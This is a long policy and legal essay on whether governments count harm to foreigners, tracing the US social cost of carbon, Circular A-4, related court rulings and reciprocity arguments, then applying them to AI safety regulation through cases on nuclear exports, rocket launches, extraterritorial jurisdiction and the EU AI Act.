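Even purely self-interested countries can gain by counting one another's losses, but only if enough of them do it. The longest trial of this idea is the American social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. From 2010 to 2017, and again from 2021 to January 2025, US agencies used a figure that included damage in every country.

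### One tonne, two prices

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Ohio does the same damage in Bangladesh as a tonne from Dhaka. The global figure adds up the damage everywhere, and a country's domestic figure is its share of that total. Kotchen divides a global figure of $40 a tonne among countries and regions, using an average of three economic models. The US share is $4.24, or 10.6%, while the European Union's is nearly 14% and South Africa's is below 1%. These shares reflect the modellers' assumptions more than measurements, and they roughly follow the size of each economy.

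American agencies began pricing carbon after losing in court. In 2006 the Department of Transportation set fuel standards for light trucks but assigned no dollar value to the reduction in emissions, because it thought the value too uncertain. A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that the value was "certainly not zero". Agencies then produced a confusing range of figures, which Howard and Schwartz's *Think Global* (2017) traces. In 2008 the EPA used $40 or $68 for the world and $1 or $4 for the United States, depending on the discount rate. A year later the highway safety agency used $33 for the world and $2 for the United States.

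The Obama administration set up an interagency group to choose one set of figures, and in 2010 the group chose global ones. It estimated the domestic share at 7% to 23%, but called that range "approximate, provisional, and highly speculative". Howard and Schwartz count at least 83 federal rules and planning decisions up to mid-2016 that used the group's figures for carbon or similar ones for methane.

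President Trump disbanded the group in March 2017, and agencies switched to domestic figures. President Biden restored global figures in 2021, and the EPA published a much higher estimate in 2023.

| Administration | Whose damage counts | Value of a tonne emitted in 2020 | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Everyone's | $49 | 3% |
| Trump, first term | Americans' | $7 or $1 | 3% or 7% |
| Biden, 2021 | Everyone's | $51 | 3% |
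| Biden, EPA estimate of 2023 | Everyone's | $190 | 2% |
| Trump, second term | No official figure | None | None |

The fall from $49 to $7 came from leaving out other countries, since both figures use a 3% discount rate. Raising the rate to 7% cut the value by another factor of seven. The later jump from $51 to $190 came from newer research and a lower discount rate, since the $51 figure already counted foreigners in full.

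The choice between the domestic and global figures could reverse a decision. In 2015 the US Forest Service analysed a plan that would allow new coal mines in Colorado. In its draft, the agency found the plan acceptable counting only damage to Americans, but said doing nothing might be better counting damage to everyone. It proposed to go ahead. After academics and environmental groups objected, it dropped the domestic estimate and kept the global one. It also lowered its estimate of the emissions, and recommended the plan again.

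### Circular A-4

Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis. The 2003 version told agencies to focus on benefits and costs to "citizens and residents of the United States". An agency could also estimate effects abroad, but had to report them separately. The Obama administration treated climate change as a special case.

The budget office rewrote the guide in November 2023. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, explain that it now told agencies to consider effects on American strategic interests, on Americans living abroad and, in some cases, on foreigners living abroad. The circular listed four circumstances in which counting those foreigners might be especially appropriate:

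- Their losses are a useful stand-in for effects on Americans that are hard to estimate directly.
- Their losses are a useful stand-in for effects on wider national interests.
- Counting them might lead other countries to regulate the same harm, or to keep doing so.
- A domestic or international legal obligation requires or supports it.

Three of the four concern benefits to the United States, so even the most outward-looking version of the guide relied mainly on national self-interest. It never told agencies that foreigners matter equally. An agency that did a global analysis also had to show the effects on Americans separately, unless it could not do so with reasonable accuracy.

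An AI regulator could have used the third circumstance to justify a safeguard against an engineered pandemic, if it had reason to think that China would adopt a similar one. It would have had more trouble justifying a safeguard against thefts from mobile money accounts in Kenya, because Kenya has no frontier developers to regulate in return.

The new guide didn't last long enough for anyone to find out whether other countries would reciprocate. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw it, and the 2003 version of Circular A-4 returned. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, points out that the matching guide for public spending, Circular A-94, had similar contents but was still in force when she wrote. She also notes that agencies often ignored the 2003 Circular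 A-4, and that some analyses of major rules gave no numerical estimate of benefits. A foreign government therefore couldn't tell from the guide alone how much weight Washington gives its people.

In May 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) went further than the 2003 text. It told agencies to analyse greenhouse gases only as far as their statutes plainly require, and to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more. Under the memo, agencies that must estimate emissions should not put a money value on the damage, because the uncertainties are too great. If an appeals court rules that a statute requires a money value, the agency should ask the Justice Department whether it has to follow that ruling in other cases.

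The memo is hard to defend even on the domestic-welfare view. Gayer and Viscusi wanted agencies to use a smaller figure that covered only damage to Americans, whereas the memo leaves even that damage without a money value.

### Two rulings on global benefits

In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), makers of commercial refrigerators challenged new efficiency standards, arguing that the statute allowed only a national analysis and never mentioned global effects. The federal appeals court in Chicago disagreed. It accepted the department's reasoning that saving energy at home has effects worldwide, which are therefore relevant to a national policy. The companies also objected that the department compared global benefits with national costs, but they didn't identify any global costs that it left out.

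In *California v. Bernhardt* (2020), a federal trial judge in California struck down the Interior Department's repeal of most of a 2016 rule on methane leaks from oil and gas wells on public land. The department had justified the repeal on economic grounds by switching to a domestic value for methane, which left out harm to foreigners. The judge found that the department had disregarded the scientific and economic case for the global value, and that a presidential order could not change what the best available science was.

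*Zero Zone* lets an agency count global benefits under one energy statute, but doesn't require it to. *Bernhardt* comes closer to a requirement, but it is a trial judge's decision and doesn't bind other courts. Three months later, a judge in Wyoming struck down the original methane rule as well, largely because he thought the department had regulated air pollution under a power to prevent waste. Opponents of the EPA's limits on power plants had raised a similar objection to global benefits in another court, but the EPA replaced those limits before the judges ruled.

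### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and this endangerment finding was the legal basis for its climate rules. In February 2026 the agency repealed the finding for vehicles, along with all its greenhouse gas standards for them. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's summary, the EPA gave three main reasons. It now reads the Clean Air Act as covering only pollution with direct local or regional effects, considers emissions from new American vehicles too small to endanger anyone, and thinks regulating them is costly and futile. The programme's legal analysis, *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), objects that the EPA dropped its open challenge to climate science but still relies on a scientific conclusion when it says these emissions are too insignificant to matter.

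The first reason excludes harm to foreigners and also harm that reaches Americans through the world's atmosphere. If a court read an AI statute the same way, a regulator could act against a local accident but not a pandemic.

The futility argument depends on other countries' emissions being fixed, whereas supporters of reciprocity assume that those emissions respond to what one country does. Nearly every country could truthfully say that its own cars make little difference to the climate, and if they all acted on that reasoning, none would cut emissions.

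Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on the day the repeal was published, and 24 states followed in March. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) shows that challengers asked the appeals court in Washington to suspend the repeal, and separately to pause the case while the EPA reconsidered. As of 11 August, it listed no decision on either request, and the main written arguments had not begun. If the courts accept the EPA's reading of the Act, later presidents will need a new law to restore the standards.

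The EPA also plans to repeal its carbon limits for power plants, but by August that proposal had spent more than three months under White House review. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, suggests that a lawsuit is the reason. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for climate damage, and the Justice Department supports the companies. The department argues that Congress made the EPA, not state courts, the main regulator of greenhouse gases, which is an awkward position while the EPA denies having that power.

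American policy on foreign climate damage reversed in 2017, 2021 and 2025, so other governments have good reason to doubt any American promise that depends on guidance a new president can withdraw.

### The argument from reciprocity

Howard and Schwartz argue that using the global figure serves American interests. Emissions cuts abroad also help Americans, and Howard and Schwartz estimate that foreign climate policies brought the United States at least $60 billion to $231 billion in benefits over five years. They expect other countries to be more willing to count American losses if the United States counts theirs.

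They suggest several ways this could work. Governments that deal with one another repeatedly can each cooperate for as long as the others do. A small group of large emitters can act first and make it more attractive for others to join. A reputation for fairness may also help. In one common experiment, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and a second player can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Second players often reject offers below 20% of the sum, although accepting would leave them better off.

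Howard and Schwartz are not neutral, since they worked for the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, which had defended the global figure in *Zero Zone*. But they admit that economists disagree about how best to model climate negotiations, and they cite an article that found 25 possible structures. In Porchlight Books' *Climate Justice in Theory and Practice*, an excerpt from a 2025 book, Cass Sunstein also finds the reciprocity argument convincing. He thinks there is a sufficient moral reason too, because a country should take into account the harm it does to another.

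Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, described the global figure as in effect a proxy for the policy changes that American rules would bring about abroad. Kotchen's estimate that a tonne cut anywhere saves Americans $4.24 allows a rough check of that claim. An American cut would be worth $40 to Americans only if each tonne led to about 8.4 tonnes of cuts elsewhere. The United States emits roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so even if every other country matched its cuts in proportion, each American tonne would lead to about seven more, slightly short of the 8.4 needed.

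The domestic share is uncertain. At 23%, the top of the interagency group's range, self-interest would justify the full global value if each tonne cut in America led to between three and four tonnes cut abroad. If it led to only one, the self-interested figure would be $8.48. Reciprocity therefore supports a value above the domestic one, but the full global value requires either a very strong response from other countries or some concern for foreigners themselves.

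Michael Greenstone, a former chief economist of the same council, compared climate policy to a business deal. He said the United States had spent 15 to 20 years waiting for other countries to go first, and that this approach hadn't worked. He also said the country would probably drop its rules if it learned that China would never cut emissions. On this account, American concern for foreigners depends on what their governments do.

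### The value each country would prefer

Kotchen shows why countries that accept reciprocity may still disagree about which figure to use. In his model, each country benefits from its own emissions and loses a fixed amount from every tonne emitted anywhere. The world as a whole does best if every country uses the global figure.

Some countries would lose from that arrangement. A country that suffers little from warming gains little when others cut their emissions, and its own cuts may cost more than that gain. The total gain is large enough for the winners to compensate the losers, but somebody has to arrange the payments.

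Now suppose that all countries must use the same figure and each can say which one it wants. The model implies that

*preferred figure = the country's own damage per tonne ÷ its share of the extra cuts*

The "extra cuts" are the worldwide cuts that a slightly higher figure would cause. A country with 10% of the damage and 10% of the extra cuts wants the global figure. A country with 5% of the damage and 20% of the extra cuts wants a quarter of the global figure, and one with 3% of the damage and 1% of the extra cuts wants three times the global figure.

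Kotchen also finds that a purely self-interested country can rationally adopt the global figure if it expects others to respond to its choice, or if countries interact repeatedly and can punish those that stop cooperating. The model shows that this is possible, but not that governments behave this way.

### Whether others followed the American figure

Many governments count global climate damage. Kotchen lists the European Commission and 14 countries, including the United States, that use a social cost of carbon in policy analysis. Howard and Schwartz find that many others had carbon taxes or permit prices above a rough estimate of their domestic damage, and that only China, India and Japan (excluding Tokyo's own scheme) arguably did not. Sweden and Germany valued a tonne emitted in 2030 at $167 to $168, nearly three times the American figure of $59.

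The best evidence of American influence comes from Canada and Mexico. Canada had long followed the interagency group's work, and in 2016 it agreed to use values similar to those of the United States. Mexico joined them a few months later. The International Monetary Fund also based the carbon value in its policy reviews on American numbers.

Some countries acted before the United States. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, and in 2005 the British government was already publishing work on how to use a social cost of carbon, so neither could have been following the figure that the United States adopted in 2010. High carbon prices also don't always reflect concern for foreigners. Howard and Schwartz acknowledge that governments also use carbon taxes to raise money. Since 2009, Britain has based its carbon value on the cost of meeting its own emissions targets, not on damage in other countries.

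A better test came in 2017, when the United States stopped counting foreign losses. If other governments had been counting American losses in return for the same treatment, some should then have lowered their figures. But Canada kept its global value, and Germany's environment agency raised its recommended figure to €180 a tonne in 2018. After Biden restored the global figure, Canada adopted new values in 2023, based on an EPA draft.

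This record suggests that Canada was borrowing good technical work rather than making its concern for Americans depend on American concern for Canadians. The test is limited because four years is a short time, other governments may have expected the next president to change course, and they were also responding to much else, including the American withdrawal from the Paris agreement. Still, the episode gives little support to the claim that a domestic figure would lead others to abandon their efforts.

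Emission cuts may have influenced other countries more than the accounting did. President Obama said, though he had an interest in saying so, that China began to take its emissions seriously only because it saw that the United States was going to act. He was speaking about limits on American power plants, which a foreign government can notice without reading the analysis behind them.

### How AI differs from carbon

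Suppose that two countries can each take an AI safety measure every year. The measure costs the country that takes it $3 billion and brings $2 billion of benefits to each of them. If both take it, each gains $1 billion a year. If one secretly stops, it gains $2 billion a year until the other finds out and stops too, after which neither gains anything. Cheating does not pay if

*d^k ≥ ½*

where *k* is the number of years before the other country finds out and *d* is how much a government values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. With *d* at 0.8, cheating doesn't pay if the other country discovers it within three years, but does if it stays hidden for four.

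Carbon emissions are fairly easy to monitor. Other governments can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, and the US government published the value it put on damage abroad. Restraint in AI is harder to observe because it happens mostly inside companies. An outsider can see that a model was released in May, but may not know that a regulator's tests delayed it from February, or whether the officials were worried about people at home or abroad. Foreign governments can check the risk plans that California makes large developers publish, but the accident reports, which would show whether the plans worked, are confidential.

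AI rivals can also gain faster than countries that weaken their climate rules. Weaker climate rules may save a country's industries money, but the extra warming builds up over decades and other countries have years to respond. A developer that skips a three-month delay can win customers before its rival's model is on sale. If a government believes a short lead in AI could be decisive, it will care much less about cooperation in later years. With *d* at 0.4, it would cheat even if it expected to be caught after one year.

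Cooperation should be easier on AI than on climate because fewer countries are involved. Before the Paris climate agreement, 187 countries submitted pledges, whereas the United States and China alone host most frontier AI developers. With only two main parties, each can see that its conduct affects what the other does, and neither can fail to cooperate unnoticed.

They might still want very different rules. Suppose a common standard required the United States to make 70% of the extra safety effort and China 20%, and deaths in a shared catastrophe were proportional to population. By Kotchen's formula, the United States would want regulators to count about 6% of the worldwide harm, and China would want them to count about 85%. The shares of effort are invented, but the American figure stays low as long as American companies do most of the work and Americans are only 4% of the possible victims.

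A bargain between two countries would also leave out nearly everyone else. Almost every country emits carbon, so even a small one has something to offer in return. But an American AI regulator that counted risks to foreigners only in return for similar treatment would have much more reason to consider people in China than people in Kenya, though Kenya might offer market access or votes at the United Nations.

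No government seems to have tied its AI safety rules to another's. None of the American, European, Chinese or South Korean laws described earlier makes a developer's safety duties depend on what other countries require. The closest Washington and Beijing have come is probably a November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement created no binding duty and no way to check compliance.

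Governments know how to write reciprocity conditions, and some American environmental laws contain them. A US export rule of September 2024 lets companies send certain quantum and chip-making technology without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. But it rewards governments for helping to keep technology from rivals rather than for protecting one another's people.

AI laws have spread through copying. New York and Illinois both adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes victims anywhere in the world. Neither state had to promise California anything in return, much as Canada could use American carbon estimates without a bargain. But narrower rules can be copied just as easily, and three American states have far more in common than the United States and China do. A regulator that wants other governments to count foreigners too has better evidence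 for publishing a definition or method they can adopt than for expecting them to reciprocate.

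## Whether regulators have the legal power

A regulator can adopt a method that counts risks to people abroad, or publish one for others to copy, only if its own law allows it. Courts are far more suspicious of agencies that claim jurisdiction abroad than of agencies that only weigh foreign risk, though one American judge thought the two could have much the same effect.

### A reactor for the Philippines

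In 1976 the American manufacturer Westinghouse applied for a licence to export a nuclear reactor to the Philippines. The site was in an earthquake zone near four volcanoes, and 32,000 American service members were stationed at two bases within about 40 miles. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) granted the licence in 1980. It had considered dangers to US territory and to the global commons, such as the oceans, but not to Filipinos or to the Americans at the bases. Environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against them in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1981).

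The Atomic Energy Act forbids an export that would endanger national defence and security or "the health and safety of the public". The NRC thought this gave it no power to consider harm to the citizens of the country receiving the reactor. Judge Malcolm Wilkey agreed that the agency's duty extended only to the American public within the United States. But he concluded that it was "not precluded" from considering foreign health and safety, and could refuse a licence on that ground in "unusual circumstances".

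Wilkey accepted that the NRC would make its decision in the United States, but he thought that attaching American safety standards to an export licence would direct another country's choices almost as effectively as a law meant to compel that country. The Philippine government, which wanted the reactor, made a similar complaint to the court.

Judge Spottswood Robinson agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He found it troubling that the NRC had done almost no technical review, but felt bound to defer to its reading of an unclear statute. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Nuclear Export to Philippines* (1981), a comment in *Environmental Law Reporter*, explains that he rejected the extraterritoriality argument because granting a licence to a domestic company happens entirely within the United States. The third judge had withdrawn, so neither judge's reasoning won a majority. The comment, whose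 author had represented one of the losing groups, predicts that the next court will consider the question afresh.

Robinson's reason for siding with the NRC no longer holds. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A court today would have to decide for itself whether "the public" includes people abroad, even if an AI regulator had interpreted the term to include them.

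The commissioners had also disagreed about whether a review would do any good. Victor Gilinsky thought a reactor's safety depended mainly on how well its operators ran it, which the NRC could not control from Washington. Peter Bradford replied that because the United States would have so little control later, it should at least advise on the site and the design beforehand. Bradford's argument fits open-weight AI models well, since the developer loses control of them once people download them. Gilinsky's argument is weak for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can still change the model's safeguards after people abroad start using it.

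The case is an imperfect guide to AI because the Philippines had asked for the reactor, so refusing the licence would have overridden its government's decision. Kenyans robbed by criminals using an American model did not ask for the model. A regulator that considers their losses is not overruling Kenya's government, unless that government has said it wants the model released anyway.

### Studying harm abroad

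The environmental groups also relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major decisions. Wilkey concluded that it did not apply to nuclear exports. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Massey* (1993), the same court held that it did apply to a federal science agency's plan to burn waste in Antarctica. According to a summary by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, the court reasoned that the presumption that American statutes apply only within the country does not hold when the conduct they regulate takes place mainly in the United States. The officials had made their decision in the United States, and Antarctica has no government that might object.

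In 2023, Congress narrowed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) to exclude agency decisions whose effects are "located entirely outside" US jurisdiction. The exclusion would cover a decision to approve a reactor if an accident there could harm only people in the Philippines, but not if the fallout could reach Guam. The amendment removes a duty to study foreign effects, but it does not forbid agencies from considering them.

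President Carter filled part of the gap with *Executive Order 12114* (1979), which told agencies to consider significant environmental harm to other countries, including countries uninvolved in the American project. For an uninvolved country, an agency may write a short review instead of a full impact statement.

The order exempts decisions by the president, intelligence activities, arms transfers and most export licences, but it covers exports of nuclear reactors. It defines the environment as natural and physical, so it would not apply to thefts from mobile money accounts. An agency that ignored a danger to Kenya would be disobeying the president, but the order gives nobody, including Kenyans, a right to sue.

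The order still appears to be in force. In June 2026 the *Purpose and policy* page of the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, still contained the Environmental Protection Agency's rules for carrying it out. On 25 June the EPA proposed revising those rules, according to a comment letter from the California Attorney General. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Narrows NEPA Analysis for Climate Impacts* reports that the proposal would generally leave "geographically remote" effects out of NEPA studies. That phrase could reasonably be read to include effects in other countries.

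### Rockets over the Caribbean

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American rocket launches, protects people abroad more directly. Under the rules that governed SpaceX's Starship flights in 2025, the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public could not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or one in every 10,000 launches. "The public" meant everyone not involved in the launch, whatever their nationality.

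Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 50 chance of breaking up over an island, and a break-up there would kill or seriously injure 0.01 people on average. The launch's expected casualties are 0.0002, twice the limit, so the FAA must refuse it whether the island is American or British. The FAA doesn't put a price on a life in this calculation, so local incomes make no difference either.

How well the limit protects people depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind it. In January 2025 Starship's seventh test flight exploded. People in the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory, found pieces on beaches and roads, and a car was damaged. Seven weeks later the eighth flight also exploded over the Caribbean. According to Astronomy's *FAA warns ‘catastrophic’ spaceflight mishaps pose threat to aircraft*, the FAA had allowed the eighth flight before SpaceX finished the required investigation of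 the seventh, which the agency may do only if it decides that the accident did not endanger public safety.

Before the ninth flight, the British minister Stephen Doughty wrote to the State Department about the danger to the Turks and Caicos, Anguilla and the British Virgin Islands. ProPublica, which obtained the letter, reports that he asked the United States to consider changing the launch site or trajectory or, failing that, the timing. He also asked for details of the new safety measures and enough warning to inform the public.

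The FAA approved the flight the next day, on condition that the investigation of the previous explosion was completed. It nearly doubled the length of the area closed to aircraft, from about 885 to 1,600 nautical miles, and required SpaceX to launch outside peak travel times. Britain therefore got close to its second choice, though the FAA attributed the larger area to the earlier failure and SpaceX's plan to reuse a booster. The trajectory stayed much the same. In August, Newsline TCI's *SPACEX STARSHIP FLIGHT #10 LAUNCH SCHEDULED FOR SUNDAY, AUGUST 24* reported that the tenth flight was expected to follow the route of previous missions and that the islands' government was seeking assurances from the FAA.

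The casualty limit does not cover economic losses. The main airport in the Turks and Caicos had to close during the launch window for the ninth flight. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* on later trajectories says Mexico, Cuba, Jamaica and the Cayman Islands will probably close airspace too. It calls any estimate of the long-term economic cost too speculative to help officials choose. American airlines' losses therefore also go unestimated, but those airlines can complain to their own legislators.

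A treaty gives the United States its own reason to prevent casualties abroad. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object, or whose territory is used for the launch, must pay for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim's government does not have to prove carelessness. If debris from a SpaceX launch in Texas killed someone in the Turks and Caicos, Britain could claim compensation from the United States even though SpaceX is a private company. The convention excludes claims by the launching state's own nationals, who have to rely on domestic law.

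The best-known claim arose after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, crashed in northern Canada in 1978. Canada had a strong claim but still had to negotiate. It asked for about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

No comparable treaty covers AI. If an American AI agent disabled a Kenyan hospital, Kenya would have to rely on the disputed no-harm rule and show that the United States had failed to take due care. Under a treaty like the Liability Convention, Kenya would not have to do either, and American officials would have a financial reason to prevent the accident. Such a treaty would work less well for misuse, because investigators can usually trace rocket debris to its maker more easily than they can trace a virus to the model that helped design it.

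### A pollution law that names foreign victims

Congress has occasionally told a regulator explicitly to protect people abroad. Section 115 of the Clean Air Act applies when American pollution may endanger public health or welfare in a foreign country. The EPA can act on a report from an international body or at the request of the Secretary of State. It must then notify the state where the pollution starts, which must revise its plan for controlling emissions. The affected country may take part in hearings on the revision.

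The protection covers only a country that gives the United States "essentially the same rights". A poor country can meet this condition more easily than the reciprocity that supporters of global carbon accounting hope for, because it has to offer equal legal rights, not equal cuts in pollution. Under an AI law with the same condition, Kenya could qualify by letting Americans take part in its hearings, even though it has no frontier developers to restrain.

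The EPA has never used Section 115 to force a state to cut its emissions. In January 1981, in the last days of the Carter administration, EPA head Douglas Costle concluded that American emissions were contributing to acid rain in Canada and that Canadian law offered the rights the section requires. The Reagan administration did not act on his conclusions. In 1986 a federal appeals court refused to make it act, because Costle had reached them without public notice and comment.

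The section can also make it harder to read other laws as protecting foreigners. Because Congress wrote "in a foreign country" here, a lawyer can argue that it left foreigners out wherever it wrote only "public health". That argument is strongest for other parts of the Clean Air Act. A new AI statute would not contain such a section, but opponents of a broad reading would still cite this one as an example of how Congress writes when it means to protect people abroad.

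### What German judges have decided

In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the fundamental rights in the country's constitution bind German authorities wherever they act, and that people outside Germany can invoke the rights to private communications and press freedom. Foreign journalists and others had challenged a law that let the intelligence service monitor the communications of foreigners abroad. The court gave parliament until the end of 2021 to replace the law.

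That case concerned harm by the state itself. An AI regulator usually has to decide whether to restrain a private company, which is closer to the issue in the court's climate ruling of March 2021. Some of the complainants in the climate case lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. The judges thought it conceivable that Germany had a duty to protect them from the effects of its emissions, but did not decide the point, because they found no breach either way. They reasoned that Germany could not build flood defences in Bangladesh as it could at home, and that it had joined the Paris climate agreement. The younger complainants in Germany won part of their case, because weak targets now would force severe restrictions on their freedom later.

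The court went somewhat further in July 2025. Two Yemenis whose relatives had died in an American drone strike argued that Germany had to stop the United States from using Ramstein air base for such attacks. The court held that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad if the case has a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The Yemenis lost because the court found no such danger. A licence from a German AI regulator might provide the connection, but an accident or a criminal's scam would rarely amount to a systematic violation of international law.

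In 2020 the US Supreme Court stated that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. Any duty US regulators have to consider them must therefore come from a statute or a treaty.

### Jurisdiction over conduct abroad

International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals, including companies, do elsewhere. A state may also act against foreign threats to its security and against a few crimes, such as piracy, that any state may punish. The effects doctrine also lets a state regulate conduct abroad that causes substantial harm at home.

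Jurisdiction based on territory or nationality does not depend on where the victims are. The United States may regulate a California developer even if everyone its model harms lives in Kenya. Wilkey said that if Congress clearly told an agency to consider foreign effects, no American court would prevent it from doing so.

Under the effects doctrine, a regulator's power over conduct abroad depends on where the victims are. The classic statement of the doctrine is Judge Learned Hand's 1945 ruling against the aluminium producer Alcoa. Hand held that American competition law reached a cartel of foreign producers because its members had intended to affect imports into the United States and had done so. By the same reasoning, an American regulator could act against a Chinese developer whose model helped criminals attack American hospitals, but it could not use the doctrine if the hospitals were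 in Kenya. A Kenyan regulator could, but it might have no practical way to make the company obey.

American courts have rejected claims by foreign victims even when the same scheme hurt Americans. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), buyers from Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama sued over a worldwide conspiracy to fix vitamin prices. The Supreme Court held that they could not use American competition law for losses abroad that were independent of the harm in the United States. It saw little reason for American law to replace another country's judgement about how to protect its own customers. That argument is reasonable for vitamin prices, which most governments can police, but it is weaker for frontier models because few governments can test them.

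*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) proposed an effects clause for British AI law, which would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. It recommended that the government rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could and act directly only in emergencies. This arrangement needs foreign regulators who consider risks to Britain. If an American regulator's mandate covered only risks within the United States, its assurance that a model was safe might not apply to people in Britain.

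### The presumption against extraterritoriality

American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court has tightened this rule in three main cases since 2010.

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), a mortgage company in Florida had allegedly inflated its value, and its Australian parent's share price fell when the truth came out. Australians who had bought the parent's shares in Australia sued in New York, arguing that the deception had happened in Florida. The US Supreme Court ruled against them because the relevant part of the securities law covers only purchases and sales in the United States. It therefore did not protect foreigners who bought shares on a foreign exchange, even though the alleged misconduct took place on American soil.

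In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the European Community and 26 of its member states accused an American tobacco company of taking part in a money-laundering scheme. The Court said judges should first ask whether a statute clearly applies abroad and, if it does not, whether the case involves a domestic application of it. It found that parts of the racketeering law did apply abroad, but that private claimants could sue only for injuries suffered in the United States. The Europeans had given up any claims for such injuries.

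*Abitron Austria v. Hetronic International* (2023) concerned European companies that had sold copies of an American firm's radio controls, mostly outside the United States. A jury had awarded the firm about $96 million. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the trademark law covers only use of a mark in American commerce. The law's reach depends on where the conduct it regulates takes place, so an effect on American customers or profits could not bring foreign sales within it.

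*Abitron* gives mild support for weighing foreign risk. If a statute requires a developer to get a licence before release, and a company in San Francisco applies for one, the regulated conduct is domestic even if the danger is in Nairobi. Robinson made much the same point in the reactor case. The Court also allowed recovery for losses outside the country in *WesternGeco v. ION Geophysical* (2018), though the claimant was an American company. It had lost contracts for work at sea because a rival shipped infringing parts from the United States.

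*Morrison* shows how a regulator could still lose. A court might decide that an AI statute is about offering models to users in the United States, rather than about building or releasing them. A version sold only in East Africa would then fall outside the statute, even if engineers built it in California. Legislators could avoid this by making development and release the regulated conduct, but a court would still have to decide whether the statute's purposes include protecting people abroad.

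### Market access

AI laws mostly reach foreign companies by setting conditions for selling in the domestic market. *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Yusifli, 2024) traces how this works for employers. The Act covers any company that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and any company outside the EU if its system's output is used in the EU. An American employer that uses a high-risk system to monitor staff in Lyon must therefore comply. If it uses the same system only on staff in Nairobi, the Act's rules on managing workers do not protect them.

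The reason is mostly political. A government that controls a valuable market can make foreign companies accept its terms, and it generally uses that power for the people who vote or live there. Yusifli suggests that workers abroad might still benefit from two provisions if their employer has a presence in the Union. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the authorities, and Article 86 lets "any affected person" ask for an explanation of certain decisions. But a right to complain would do little for a worker in Nairobi if what the employer did there is not a breach.

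People abroad can also benefit when a company sells one version of its product everywhere and that version complies with the regulator's rules, but Yusifli suggests that this indirect influence weakens as it spreads.

Conditions on market access can protect people abroad as well as residents. The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, although a large exception lasted until 2016, and the EU adopted its own ban in 2024. An AI law could similarly allow a developer to sell at home only if it tests its safeguards in every language it supports anywhere. Legislators would have to choose to do this, and other governments might call it interference or disguised protectionism.

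### Limits on US states

California, New York and Illinois can regulate AI developers under their general power to protect health and safety, but the US Constitution limits them in ways that do not apply to Congress. It gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states and with foreign countries, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily.

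The closest recent test is a California law that bans the sale of meat from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the law and rejected the argument that a state may never pass a law that mainly changes behaviour elsewhere. A state safety rule for every AI model sold in that state is therefore not invalid just because a developer has to change its practices in another state.

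A state rule meant mainly to protect foreigners would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. Courts may strike down a state law if its burden on trade is clearly excessive in relation to its "local benefits", and it is unclear whether preventing deaths in Kenya counts as a local benefit. California could answer that its residents care about those deaths, just as they care about how pigs are treated in Iowa. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to weigh that kind of moral benefit against an economic cost. The state laws on frontier AI are easier to defend because they cover catastrophes that kill more than 50 people anywhere, and such a catastrophe could easily happen in the state itself.

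The federal government's power over foreign affairs also limits what states can do. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. California wanted to help survivors and their families, but the Court held, by five votes to four, that the law interfered with the president's policy of settling claims through negotiation with European governments and insurers. If the federal government negotiated an agreement with China on testing AI models, a state that imposed its own terms to benefit people in China could face the same objection.

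Ordinary cooperation with foreign governments is legally safer. The Trump administration sued California over an agreement that linked its carbon market to Quebec's, and in 2020 a federal trial judge upheld the agreement. New York could reasonably argue that its power to inform "other governmental entities" allows it to warn Australia about an AI incident. A binding agreement to exchange all incident reports would carry more risk, because the Constitution requires Congress's consent for some agreements between states and foreign powers.

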